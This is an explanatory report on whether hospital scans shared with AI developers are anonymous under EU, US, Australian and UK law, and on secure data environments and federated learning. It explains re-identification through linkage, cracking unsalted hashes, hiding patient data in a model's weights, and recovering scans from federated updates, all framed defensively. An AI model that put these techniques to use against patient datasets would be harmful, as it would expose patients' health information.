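The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In September 2025 the EU's highest court decided in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal data for one holder but not for another.

The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, which took charge of Banco Popular Español in 2017 and collected comments from its shareholders. The SRB replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and shareholders complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data.

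The court held that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people it relates to, while remaining personal data for the sender. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to name recipients arose when the SRB collected the comments, and at that point it knew who had written them.

Joan's hospital is in the same position as the SRB. It keeps the list that connects P-08813 to her, so it has to tell patients about the developer even if the developer could never work out who they are. *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen, 2026) draws the same conclusion for hospitals that share coded data from clinical trials.

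The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, built its draft Guidelines 02/2026 around this ruling. But the Board says a company that processes data on the hospital's behalf must treat it as personal whenever the hospital can identify the patients. A developer hired to build a clot detector to the hospital's instructions would therefore be handling personal data, while one that decides for itself what to build would be judged by its own ability to identify Joan. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, calls this limit striking because Deloitte had itself been working for the SRB, which the court could not take into account.

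If the developer is reasonably likely to pass the scans, for example by resale, to someone who could identify the patients, the draft treats the scans as personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the developer too.

### Testing Joan's chest CT

The draft sets three tests, and data that passes all of them is anonymous. A hospital can use what the EDPB calls the simplified approach and check whether anyone at all could identify a patient, or use the contextual approach and check whether the particular people likely to obtain the data could. It can also start with the simplified approach and move to the contextual one if the data fails. The draft has no example about a scan, so what follows applies its tests to Joan's.

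The **record isolation** test requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. Joan's CT fails because no other patient's scan will have the same tens of millions of brightness values. Her age, pacemaker and 107-day gap would probably fail the test even without the image. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which five patients' records fail because each has a different combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis.

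The linkage test requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. The EDPB says data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded it elsewhere, or if it describes a bodily state that many patients share and that changes over time. A single blood pressure reading might pass. Joan's scan seems less likely to, because her ribs and collarbones change slowly and any earlier chest X-ray also shows them.

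The chance of a match depends on what the searcher knows. A search of a large archive with Joan's old X-ray would flag thousands of strangers, but someone who could first narrow the list to the eight women of her age with pacemakers would probably find her. The CT therefore probably counts as personal data if the test considers anyone who might have her X-ray and know these facts, but it might not for a developer that has neither.

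**Inference.** Nobody should be able to use the data to draw a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on that person's own data. Suppose a developer learns from the collection that patients with a certain lung pattern often return to hospital, and applies this to a new patient. The prediction is personal data about the new patient, but it does not make the collection personal data, because it comes from a general finding about such patients.

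To check whether a conclusion depends on one person, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once with the person's records and once without. The conclusion depends on that person if only the first version supports it. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, though the EDPB's draft sets no equivalent of ε.

Joan's collection would fail the test for anyone who knows she is in it. If seven of the eight women who match her had a clot, that person could infer that she probably had one too, without knowing which of the eight records is hers. The collection can also fail the test if someone can work out that she is in it and membership reveals something about her health.

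**Singling out.** A failed test isn't conclusive, so the hospital then has to ask whether someone could use the unique record to distinguish Joan from other people and treat her differently, even without knowing her name. The draft's example of a harmless unique record is a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects any of them to a particular person.

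digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, a newsletter article on the draft, welcomes this as common sense, since otherwise no detailed record could ever be anonymous. A chest CT is harder to dismiss than a cinema survey, because it is a measurement of a body that other people may also have measured. The answer depends on who has the copy:

| Who has Joan's CT and linked record | What they could use | Probable answer under the draft |
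|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The list of codes | Personal |
| A company working on the hospital's instructions | Nothing of its own | Personal, because the hospital can identify her |
| An independent developer with no other patient data, in a closed system | Little, unless the data leaks | Possibly anonymous |
| An insurer that paid for her care | Her age, pacemaker and visit dates | Personal |
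| Anyone, by public download | Whatever any downloader knows | Probably personal |

The last row matters most for public datasets. The draft lists neighbours, journalists, rogue employees, unethical companies and criminals among the people a hospital may have to consider. The hospital can argue that most of them will never see a file kept in a closed system, but it can't argue that about a file on a public website. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would try to identify a patient, because motives are hard to prove and can change. This weakens the reassuring argument that hardly anyone who receives head scans will want to do so.

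### One exposed patient is enough

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if every person in it has an insignificant chance of being identified. If a hospital shares scans from 19,402 patients, one of whom has a disease so rare that a local newspaper wrote about it, the whole collection counts as personal data unless the hospital separates that patient's record from the rest.

An average is therefore the wrong measure, because a defacing tool or a trained model can look safe on average and still leave a few patients exposed. The EDPB does make an exception for correct guesses that can't be told apart from wrong ones. In its example, a method correctly works out one employee's salary in a large organisation but doesn't reveal which of its many results is correct, so nobody could act on that result with any confidence. For a head scan, the question is then whether an attacker can use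 the software's score to judge which matches are correct.

Taken literally, this rule is very demanding for large collections, because a hospital can't look into the life of every patient in a million scans. It would have to look for groups likely to be re-identified, such as patients with rare diseases, and remove or blur their records, even though developers often want those scans most.

### Contracts, laws and the passage of time

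Hospitals usually have developers sign a promise not to identify anyone. The EDPB gives this limited weight because the parties can change or disregard a contract, so it can only support technical protections. The EDPB gives more weight to a legal ban on a method of identification, which can make that method unlikely enough to ignore, because it assumes that people generally obey the law.

A legal ban on re-identification no longer supports treating a scan as anonymous if there is concrete evidence that people will break the ban. Such evidence could be weak enforcement, a large reward for breaking the ban, or earlier breaches in similar situations. The UK Biobank listings are the kind of evidence the EDPB describes.

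Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this is stricter than the position many organisations have been working from. digidata objects that the draft undervalues contracts when they are combined with access controls, logs and audits. The criticism is fair, because the draft gives little guidance on how to weigh such combinations. But the UK Biobank incident suggests that the technical measures provide most of the protection, since contracts and training did not stop the exports there.

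Data can also stop being anonymous. Better matching software or a leak of named X-rays could make Joan identifiable years after the hospital shared her scan. From then on the data is personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for what they do with it. The EDPB recommends that holders reassess the risk periodically, and expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. If the data was never anonymous, the holder is also accountable for everything it did while treating the data as anonymous, according to PPC Land. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training company, reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous.

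The draft doesn't specify how often to reassess, or who should do it after the data has been passed on several times. A hospital that sent out copies in 2020 may not know who holds them now.

Making the data anonymous is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it, and a further exemption because the data is about health. The hospital should keep a record of how it tested the anonymised data. It should also avoid telling patients that their data is "de-identified", or using similar words, if they can still be identified from it.

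### Rules that are not yet final

The EDPB took comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026. It had not announced a final version by early December, so the draft could still change. Organisations that assessed their data under the previous 2014 guidance don't have to repeat the assessment.

The definition of personal data that the guidelines rely on is also in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have written into the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't realistically identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. They were particularly concerned by a clause under which data would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify people. A developer could have relied on that clause to treat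 Joan's scan as anonymous while selling it to an insurer who could identify her.

The member states have since rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission still have to agree on a text. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes to the GDPR as plans. For now, the existing definition applies, as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

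One argument about codes such as P-08813, made in a comment in the National Law Review, is that a lasting identifier can let a company track a person and make decisions about them without learning their name. This is a serious problem in advertising, where the company encounters the same person again online. A scan developer normally never encounters Joan, so her code is less dangerous in that setting unless someone links it to a system that makes decisions about her.

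### The United States: a list or an expert

US health privacy law is narrower in scope. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, health insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. Once a hospital has de-identified data by either of the two methods HIPAA allows, the law no longer applies to that data, whoever receives it. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the point of de-identification as legal rather than technical, which fits this system well.

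The first route, called Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left. Here are the items that matter most for Joan:

| Item on the list | Joan's original files | What the list requires |
|---|---|---|
| Names | In the header and the report | Remove, including from the image |
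| Medical record numbers | 4471902 | Remove; a new code is allowed if it isn't derived from her details |
| Dates, except the year | 4 March and 19 June 2025 | Remove |
| Ages over 89 | She is 71 | Her age can stay |
| Device serial numbers | In the header | Remove |
| Full-face photographs and comparable images | None in the chest CT | Nothing to remove |

Joan's shifted dates are an awkward case because they are false but preserve the exact gap between her visits. A cautious hospital that wanted to keep the shifted dates would not rely on the list.

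It is unclear under HIPAA whether a head CT like hers counts as an image "comparable" to a full-face photograph. The separate slices don't look like a face, but free software can reconstruct a face from them, which face recognition can match to a photograph. A hospital that releases intact head scans under the first route therefore takes a legal risk as well as a privacy risk. If the recipient signs an agreement, HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set" for research, which can include real dates but still not full-face or comparable images.

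The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Read literally, it could include the shape of Joan's ribs, and then no chest scan would qualify. Hospitals don't read it that way. Under government guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification is not by itself actual knowledge that a patient is identifiable. So a US hospital could know about the experiments on matching chest X-rays and still use the first route, whereas the EDPB expects a European hospital to take the latest techniques into account.

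On the second route, someone with suitable statistical expertise decides that the risk of identification by an expected recipient is "very small" and documents the reasons. HIPAA sets no numerical limit, and the result can depend on which people the expert counts. If the expert counts only the women in the collection who share Joan's age and pacemaker, her risk is 1 in 8, or 0.125. If the expert instead counts all such women in the region, and one in 100 of the 5,000 71-year-old women there has a pacemaker, her risk is 1 in 50, or 0.02, well below the common limit of 0.09. The lower figure is appropriate for a developer with no list of patients, but not for an insurer that knows who was scanned.

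### Dinerstein and Weill Cornell

Matt Dinerstein was a patient at the University of Chicago Medical Center in 2015. The university later gave Google several years of patients' records for research on predicting medical events. The university had removed names and other identifiers, but the records still included treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes, from which it had also tried to remove identifiers. Dinerstein sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with what it knew from their phones, such as when they had been at the hospital.

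A federal court dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown a concrete injury. He did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's agreement with the university that shared his records prohibited it from doing so. The courts never decided whether someone could have identified him from the records.

This leaves American patients with little chance of challenging a transfer before someone misuses the data, because HIPAA gives them no right to sue and other claims require an injury. The agreement's promise not to identify anyone also counted in Google's favour, but under the EDPB's draft such a promise would not make the data anonymous. The test under the GDPR would be whether Google had the means to identify patients. It might well have had them, since it holds the location history of many of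 the same people.

On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that unnamed individuals had entered information about radiology patients into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's policies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The institution learned of this on 6 September. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and has found no evidence of misuse.

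Weill Cornell stressed that the information did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. But it still contained medical record numbers, the hospital's identification number for each scan, dates and times of service, healthcare providers' names, and diagnoses. Record numbers and exact dates are both on HIPAA's list of identifiers, so leaving out patients' names was not enough to de-identify the data. Anyone with access to the hospital's systems could use the record number to look up a patient.

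### Australia: I-MED and Harrison.ai

Australia's Privacy Act protects information about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. After news coverage in 2024 revealed that I-MED had transferred scans and reports to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with Harrison.ai, the privacy commissioner applied this test to the transfer.

I-MED had used several of the methods hospitals apply to scan files. It ran text recognition software over the records, used two hashing techniques to replace patient numbers and similar identifiers, shifted dates, grouped some details into broad categories so that unusual patients would not stand out, and blanked text in and near the borders of images.

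A hash turns a number into a scrambled string that can't be directly turned back. Hashing alone offers little protection if the original number is short, because someone who knows the method can hash all ten million possible seven-digit patient numbers in seconds and look for the match. A hospital prevents this by mixing in a value that it keeps secret. The regulator's concern about this was reasonable, since the Australian claims release of 2016 had failed partly because outsiders worked out how the department had scrambled doctors' numbers.

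The commissioner closed the case because these steps, along with the limits on what Annalise.ai could do, had reduced the risk enough. The case never went beyond preliminary inquiries, in which the regulator gathers information to decide whether to investigate. The outcome of those inquiries is weaker evidence than an attempt to re-identify patients from a sample would have been. The commissioner can still investigate I-MED.

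The same transfer might have failed under the EDPB's draft. I-MED had sent a few records with personal information still in them, but the Australian regulator did not treat this as a reason to doubt the rest. Under the European rule that every person must be protected, the entire collection would have counted as personal data until someone found and removed those records. I-MED would also have had to tell its patients about Annalise.ai, because it could identify them when it took the scans.

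### The UK: data protection and medical confidentiality

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU, and its 2025 data protection reform did not change it. British courts may take account of *EDPS v SRB* but don't have to follow it. The UK's regulator had already taken a similar position, accepting that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

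The Information Commissioner's Office suggests testing data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. The intruder can search the internet and public records and ask questions, but has no special skills and won't commit a crime. Such a person would have trouble identifying Joan from her chest CT, but might do better with an intact head scan and a public face search website. For sensitive data, a hospital may also have to consider people with more skill or inside knowledge.

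Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. There are defences, for example for people testing how well the data is protected. The law is a stronger barrier than a promise in a contract, but it depends on someone noticing the re-identification, and it won't deter a buyer in a country where the UK can't enforce it.

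British doctors and hospitals must follow data protection law, and they also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions. A hospital can normally disclose what it has learned about a patient only if the patient agrees, a law or court requires it, or the public interest is strong enough to justify it. Agreement can be implied when the disclosure is for the patient's own treatment, but the regulator rejected this argument when the Royal Free used it to justify the DeepMind test.

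When researchers in England and Wales need identifiable records and can't practicably ask every patient for consent, they can apply for approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. An independent group advises on whether to set aside the duty of confidentiality for that project. An approved project must still comply with data protection law.

The duty of confidentiality usually doesn't cover properly anonymised data. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that pharmacists would not breach confidentiality by passing prescription data without patients' names to Source Informatics, a company that wanted to buy it. A hospital can rely on the same reasoning to share scans if they really are anonymous. But it needs another justification to let the developer's staff anonymise the scans, because they would see patients' names before removing them.

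Data protection law in the UK and the EU covers only living people, but a doctor's duty of confidentiality can continue after a patient's death. HIPAA protects records for 50 years after death. Many older scans in hospital archives are of patients who have since died, and an inherited disease may make their families identifiable.

### What patients are told and may refuse

| | What the hospital has to tell patients | What they can refuse |
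|---|---|---|
| EU | Who will receive their data, even if it is anonymous for the recipient, and that the hospital will anonymise it | Depends on the legal basis and the country; some patients can object, and the hospital can sometimes override them |
| US | How it uses records in general, but not each transfer of de-identified data | Nothing, once the data is de-identified |
| Australia | How it handles personal information in general | Nothing, once the data is de-identified |
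| England | How it uses personal data, including who receives it | Use of confidential records for research and planning, through the national opt-out, but generally not use of anonymised data |

European patients have the strongest right to know about a transfer, because the hospital's duty to tell them depends on whether the hospital can identify them, not on whether the developer can. They don't always have a right to stop the transfer, but the European Health Data Space, a new EU system for access to health records, will let them opt out of research and other secondary uses.

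England's opt-out probably covers less than many people who registered for it expect. If Joan opted out, her hospital could still anonymise her scan and give it to a developer. A hospital may choose to exclude everyone who has opted out, but the national rules don't normally require this for anonymous data.

In all four systems, a patient's refusal works best before the scan leaves the hospital. If the hospital deletes the list of codes to make the data more anonymous, it can no longer find P-08813 when Joan asks to withdraw. If it keeps the list, it can ask the developer to delete her record, but a thief could steal the list. Deleting the scan also will not remove what a model has already learned from it.

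## What do secure data environments and federated learning protect against?

A hospital that can't show that its scans are anonymous can still let a developer train a model on them without handing them over. It can give the developer access inside a secure data environment, or run the developer's training program where the scans are stored, which is called federated learning. Both make it much harder for someone to take a whole collection of scans. But the developer still wants to leave with a trained model, and models are the hardest output to check.

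### The Five Safes

Secure data environments typically follow the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics originally developed, according to BioNews. It divides a decision about access into five questions, as *The Five Safes* explains. Suppose a company wants to train a clot detector on 20,000 chest CTs from Joan Pritchard's hospital:

| | Question | The hospital's answer |
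|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? | A committee approves a clot detector and nothing else |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Four named engineers take a training course and sign an agreement |
| Safe data | Could the data itself identify someone? | Staff clean the headers and shift the dates |
| Safe settings | Does the system limit misuse and mistakes? | The engineers work on computers that the hospital controls |
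| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a patient? | Staff inspect every file before it leaves |

The *Five Safe Framework* from HDR UK, the national health data research institute, describes its five controls as adjustable rather than simply on or off. For example, a project on broken jaws needs scans that show the face, so the hospital could accept riskier data and tighten the other four controls. The patients' privacy would then depend on those four controls continuing to work.

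### From approval to export

The committee can refuse a project that is unlawful or unlikely to help patients, but it can't detect an applicant who lies about their plans. The hospital therefore also has to watch what the engineers do.

Each engineer logs in with a personal account. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, makes a stolen password less useful, but it does little to stop a colleague from sharing access. Two of the UK Biobank exports involved people who had used a registered researcher's account.

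Once inside, the engineers can open scans and run programs on them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the operator logs their work, sets their computing power and stops them from importing outside data without permission. The import rule is a strong barrier to linkage, because an engineer who had Joan's old X-ray could not upload it and search the collection for a match. But an engineer who knew her could still look for a woman of 71 with a pacemaker and two visits 107 days apart. The log would record that search, but someone would have to notice it.

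An engineer can also photograph the screen with a phone. If a table shows 50 patients at a time, capturing all 20,000 takes 400 pictures, or a little over an hour at ten seconds each. Photographing every slice of their CTs at the same speed would take about 19 months without a break. Screen capture is therefore a serious threat to the health records that accompany scans, and to any single patient, but it is an impractical way to steal a whole scan collection.

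Some services avoid the problem by letting users send in code and receive results without seeing the data. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues note in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that this gives users a theoretical reason to hide individual records in their results. This arrangement would also be awkward for imaging developers, who often need to look at the scans their model got wrong.

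Secure data environments and federated learning don't protect patients from the people who run the system. Some of the staff who clean the scans, repair the software and manage the accounts can see more than any researcher can. The engineers on the NHS Federated Data Platform had this kind of access. The hospital can limit each administrator's access and have someone outside the team review the logs. It also has to defend the environment against hackers, because a system holding many patients' records is an attractive target.

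Finally, the engineers ask to export a table of results and the trained model. *Developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, from DARE UK, a British programme on infrastructure for sensitive data, describes the rule that staff must check every file before it leaves the secure environment. UK Biobank's platform did not have this check.

### Why scans are awkward to keep in one place

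Chest CTs of the size described earlier take up roughly 90 to 140 megabytes each before compression, so 20,000 of them take up two to three terabytes. The hospital benefits because an export that large would be easy to notice. Two terabytes would take almost two days to send on a 100-megabit connection, whereas a table with 200 characters about each patient is only 4 megabytes. However, the hospital has to pay to store the scans and each resized or cleaned version the engineers make.

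The engineers also need to import specialised software, and perhaps an existing model to start from. They could use any import to bring in outside data, so staff have to check each one. Training on three-dimensional scans needs graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and the company can't use its own if the scans have to stay where they are.

Public supercomputers could help. Brännvall and colleagues point to the EU's AI factories, which offer computing power for training models. One of these centres plans to emphasise sensitive data such as health information. They caution that a hospital would have to check whether a given centre has the controls of a secure environment. If no suitable centre exists, developers will press for copies of the scans, as UK Biobank's imaging researchers did.

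### An output nobody can read

Staff can check a table fairly easily by looking for rows that describe only a few patients. Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues (2021) hid every category with fewer than seven people when they published statistics on a collection of British chest scans in *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*.

A trained model may contain millions of numbers, usually in a file that people can't read. Ritchie and colleagues explain why checkers can't treat it as a large table. Some types of model, such as support vector machines, store training records as part of how they work. Others have so many adjustable numbers that a few may reflect one unusual patient. There is also no agreed standard for how closely a reconstructed image must resemble the original to count as a disclosure. A rough copy of a scan with an unusual tumour might mean nothing to a stranger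 but be recognisable to the staff who treated the patient.

A dishonest user could also hide data in a model on purpose. Suppose the clot detector has 100 million numbers, each stored as 32 binary digits. By replacing only the last digit of each number, the user could hide 12.5 megabytes of data, three times what the table of 20,000 patients needs, and the model's answers would barely change. Staff could erase this hidden data by rounding the numbers before release, but a more careful user could hide data in digits that survive rounding.

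### Testing a model before it leaves

In 2021, *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* called for urgent work on the problem, because operators had designed their checks for graphs and tables. Brännvall and colleagues report that researchers who interviewed staff at twenty such environments found no mature process for assessing models. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) then proposed that staff attack each model before releasing it, using patient data withheld from the developer.

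*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes free software for this called SACRO-ML. It works in two stages. The first, before training, warns developers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree, a common type of model, sorts patients into ever smaller groups. By default a group can contain a single patient, but the operator can set a higher minimum.

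After training, the software runs three simulated attacks on the model. The first is ordinary membership inference. The second is a harsher version in which the attacker learns from the model's answers for the actual training and test patients, which a real attacker would rarely have. The third removes one fact from each record, such as whether the patient smokes, and tests whether the model's confidence reveals it. If this attack recovers the missing fact for 12% of training patients and 4% of the others, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests a leak.

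Smith and colleagues intend the harsher tests to show the worst that could happen after release. But these tests use only the model's outputs, and Brännvall and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a model's parameters. The software also mainly supports standard models for tabular data, so a team with a large CT model would have to do more of the work itself.

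A test can also be too weak to detect a real leak. Suppose it wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and staff run it on 1,000 training patients. If the model leaks nothing, they should still expect one false alarm on average, and they would see three or more about 8% of the time. Two patients who really are exposed could therefore easily go unnoticed. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try their methods on models with known leaks first, and to report the smallest leak each method can detect.

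If staff find exposed patients, removing their records and retraining the model may not solve the problem. In an experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Some previously safe records became exposed, apparently because they were now the most unusual left. Training on more patients helps, but according to the University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, effectively eliminating the risk would take impractically large datasets.

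These tests take a lot of computing for imaging models because some attacks need several reference models, each of which can take about as much computing as the original. Staff also have to run the tests before anyone deletes the scans, ideally with a random group of patients set aside before training began. Findata, the Finnish authority that grants access to health data, uses a less demanding method. Brännvall and colleagues report that it asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model and will use it, with attack testing as one question among many. The questionnaire can identify models that need a closer look, but it relies on the applicant's answers.

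The hospital could instead keep the model and let the company send it scans to analyse. The hospital could limit the number of queries, hide the confidence scores and shut down the service if someone invents a better attack. Attackers have ways around such limits. Brännvall and colleagues mention an AI provider that reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had sent its models over 16 million requests in order to copy them. A service open only to named hospitals would be harder to abuse in this way.

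### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the scans don't even move to a shared environment. Suppose three hospitals train the clot detector together:

1. A coordinator, perhaps the company, sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model briefly on its own scans, which changes the model's numbers slightly.
3. Each hospital sends back its changes, called an update.
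4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and begins the next round with the new model.

If one of the model's numbers becomes 0.40 at a hospital with 5,000 scans, 0.50 at one with 3,000 and 0.20 at one with 2,000, the new value is 0.39, the average weighted by number of scans. Training repeats this for every number over many rounds.

Federated learning leaves no central collection of scans that someone could steal or resell, and a hospital that loses confidence in the project can stop taking part. But each hospital needs its own graphics processors and has to prepare its scans the same way as the others. It also has to check the company's program, because a malicious one could copy patients' records into the model update that leaves the hospital.

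### What an update can reveal

A model update can reveal a scan even when everyone follows the protocol. Take a simple model that multiplies each pixel's brightness xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, then adds up the results and a constant b. If a hospital trains it on one scan and the model's error is e, the change to wᵢ is proportional to e × xᵢ and the change to b is proportional to e. Anyone who sees the update can divide the change to each weight by the change to b to get the exact brightness of the corresponding pixel.

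If the hospital trains on 100 scans at once, the same division gives only a weighted blend of the scans. Real image models are also more complicated, so an attacker usually starts with a random image and adjusts it until it would produce the observed update. Brännvall and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a server that saw each participant's updates could reconstruct training data or infer who was in it.

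Secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the server. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to report changes of 5, 3 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts:

| | True change | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and C | Shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 | +11 | | 36 |
| B | 3 | −20 | | +4 | −13 |
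| C | 7 | | −11 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The server can compute the total, 15, but not what any one hospital sent. With two hospitals, this protects neither from the other, because each can subtract its own change from the total. Adding more hospitals helps, unless all but one of them combine their changes.

The combined total of the sites' messages can still reveal something about a patient, and so can the finished model. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), secure aggregation hid each site's message but did not limit what the final result revealed about a donor.

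The hospitals can add random noise to their updates to give the combined update a differential privacy guarantee, though this reduces accuracy. If ten hospitals each supply a tenth of the required noise, the protection depends on all ten doing so.

Sweden's data protection authority considered these risks in a project between two healthcare providers. Brännvall and colleagues report that the authority could not rule out that the providers would gain access to each other's personal data, because each would hold the joint model and could attack it. The authority said this did not apply to every form of federated learning.

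### Is a federated model as accurate?

The COVID-19 study of 20 hospital sites mentioned earlier used federated learning. Dayan and colleagues (2021) reported that the shared model's AUROC was on average 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. This shows the benefit of cooperating, but not what the hospitals lost by not pooling their scans.

Measuring how much model quality is lost through federated learning requires a comparison with training on pooled data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. To make this comparison, Sheller and colleagues (2020) divided an existing collection of brain tumour MRI scans among the ten institutions that had supplied them. The model trained by federated learning reached 99% of the quality of one trained on the pooled scans. This is encouraging, but researchers had already prepared and labelled the scans consistently. Hospitals starting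 from their own archives may get worse results, and adding noise to protect privacy would reduce quality further.

### What is operating and what is planned

| Arrangement | How a developer uses the data | Check on what leaves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database | Downloads a copy | None after approval | Built in 2020; current access unclear |
| NHS secure data environments | Logs in to one of 12 environments | Staff check outputs | Operating; full imaging coverage planned |
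| Health Data Research Service | Applies once for access to several environments | The environments check outputs | Due to operate by December 2026 |
| European Health Data Space | Gets a permit and works in a secure environment | A public body reviews downloads | Law in force; most research access from March 2029 |
| UK guidance on genomic data | Works in a secure environment | Output controls expected | Published in July 2026 |

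The chest imaging database is the closest British precedent for sharing scans with AI developers, and it relied on copies of the scans. By February 2022 it held over 60,000 images from more than 27 hospital trusts, and 16 research groups were using them, according to NHS England's *Setting standards for testing artificial intelligence*. Software removed patients' identities before the scans were stored. A committee with at least 14 advisers, including two for patients or ethics, then assessed each application for access, according to *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)* by NHSX, the NHS's former technology unit.

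Approved organisations received login details by encrypted email, and NHSX's *Accessing the NCCID data* included a short program for downloading all the data. NHS England's *How patient data is used in the NCCID* describes access as monitored, audited and limited to a year, with the option to renew. But if an organisation had already downloaded the scans, cancelling its login would not get them back.

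The database did handle testing well. Cushnan and colleagues explain that the NHS kept some patients' scans out of the shared set so that it could test companies' models on them itself, without the companies needing those scans. Licences were due to expire with the emergency notice that allowed the NHS to collect the data without consent. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) privacy notice*, last edited in June 2026, still lists technology companies among the possible recipients, so it is unclear whether any still have access.

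The NHS has since committed to giving researchers access to data in secure environments instead of sending it to them. NHS England's *Data for Research and Development Programme* (2026) reports that the 12 research environments were hosting 559 projects by December 2025, but concludes that the programme only partially met its objectives. NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26* found that some environments were much readier than others. It describes full imaging coverage as a plan, so developers can't yet assume that a given environment holds the scans they need.

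The Health Data Research Service is a government-owned company that will provide a single point of access to these environments. In April 2026, the health minister Zubir Ahmed committed to having it operating by December, with further capabilities to follow (Ahmed (2026), in *Health Data Research Service*). Plans include access to diagnostic images. A single application should save developers time, but it won't make trained models easier to check.

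The UK government's genomic guidance covers how holders of publicly funded genetic data should decide who may use it. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the guidance's expectations as secure data environments, controls on access from abroad and security based on the Five Safes. The guidance does not cover a hospital that shares only scans.

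The European Health Data Space will put similar controls into law. Researchers and companies will need a permit, and only people named in the permit will be able to work with the data, in an environment that logs what they do. Under Article 73 of the regulation, the public body in charge must review downloads so that only non-personal data leaves the environment. For a trained model, that body will have to decide whether anyone could extract a patient's data from it. European regulators haven't yet specified how to test for that.

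## What should a data-sharing arrangement have to show before scans are released?

A data-sharing arrangement should have to make privacy claims that someone else can check. For example, a hospital could report that "testers tried 60 times to export a patient's record and failed every time". After sellers offered its records on Xianyu, UK Biobank told volunteers that their data remained "safe and secure", which volunteers can't check. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, also question whether reassurance about identification answers volunteers' concerns.

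Suppose Joan Pritchard's hospital wants to share chest X-rays from 120,000 patients, including hers, with a company building software to detect lung disease. Each X-ray comes with the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and shifted visit dates. Before release, the hospital should be able to support these claims:

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| We know who receives what, and why | A public list of recipients, data and purposes that matches the access logs | A privacy notice mentioning "partners" |
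| We have considered realistic attackers | A written list of attackers, what they know and the galleries they could search | "The scans contain no names" |
| Known attacks fail | Attacks on the exact files due for release | A published score for the cleaning tool |
| No small group is exposed | Results for each patient and for rare diseases | A low average |
| Nobody can export patient records | Live attempts to take out test records | A contract and a training course |
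| Old copies are gone | Audits of recipients' computers and backups | Signed confirmations |
| We would notice misuse | A drill that staff don't expect | No known incidents |
| We honour objections | A check of the final files against the list of objectors | The number of objections received |
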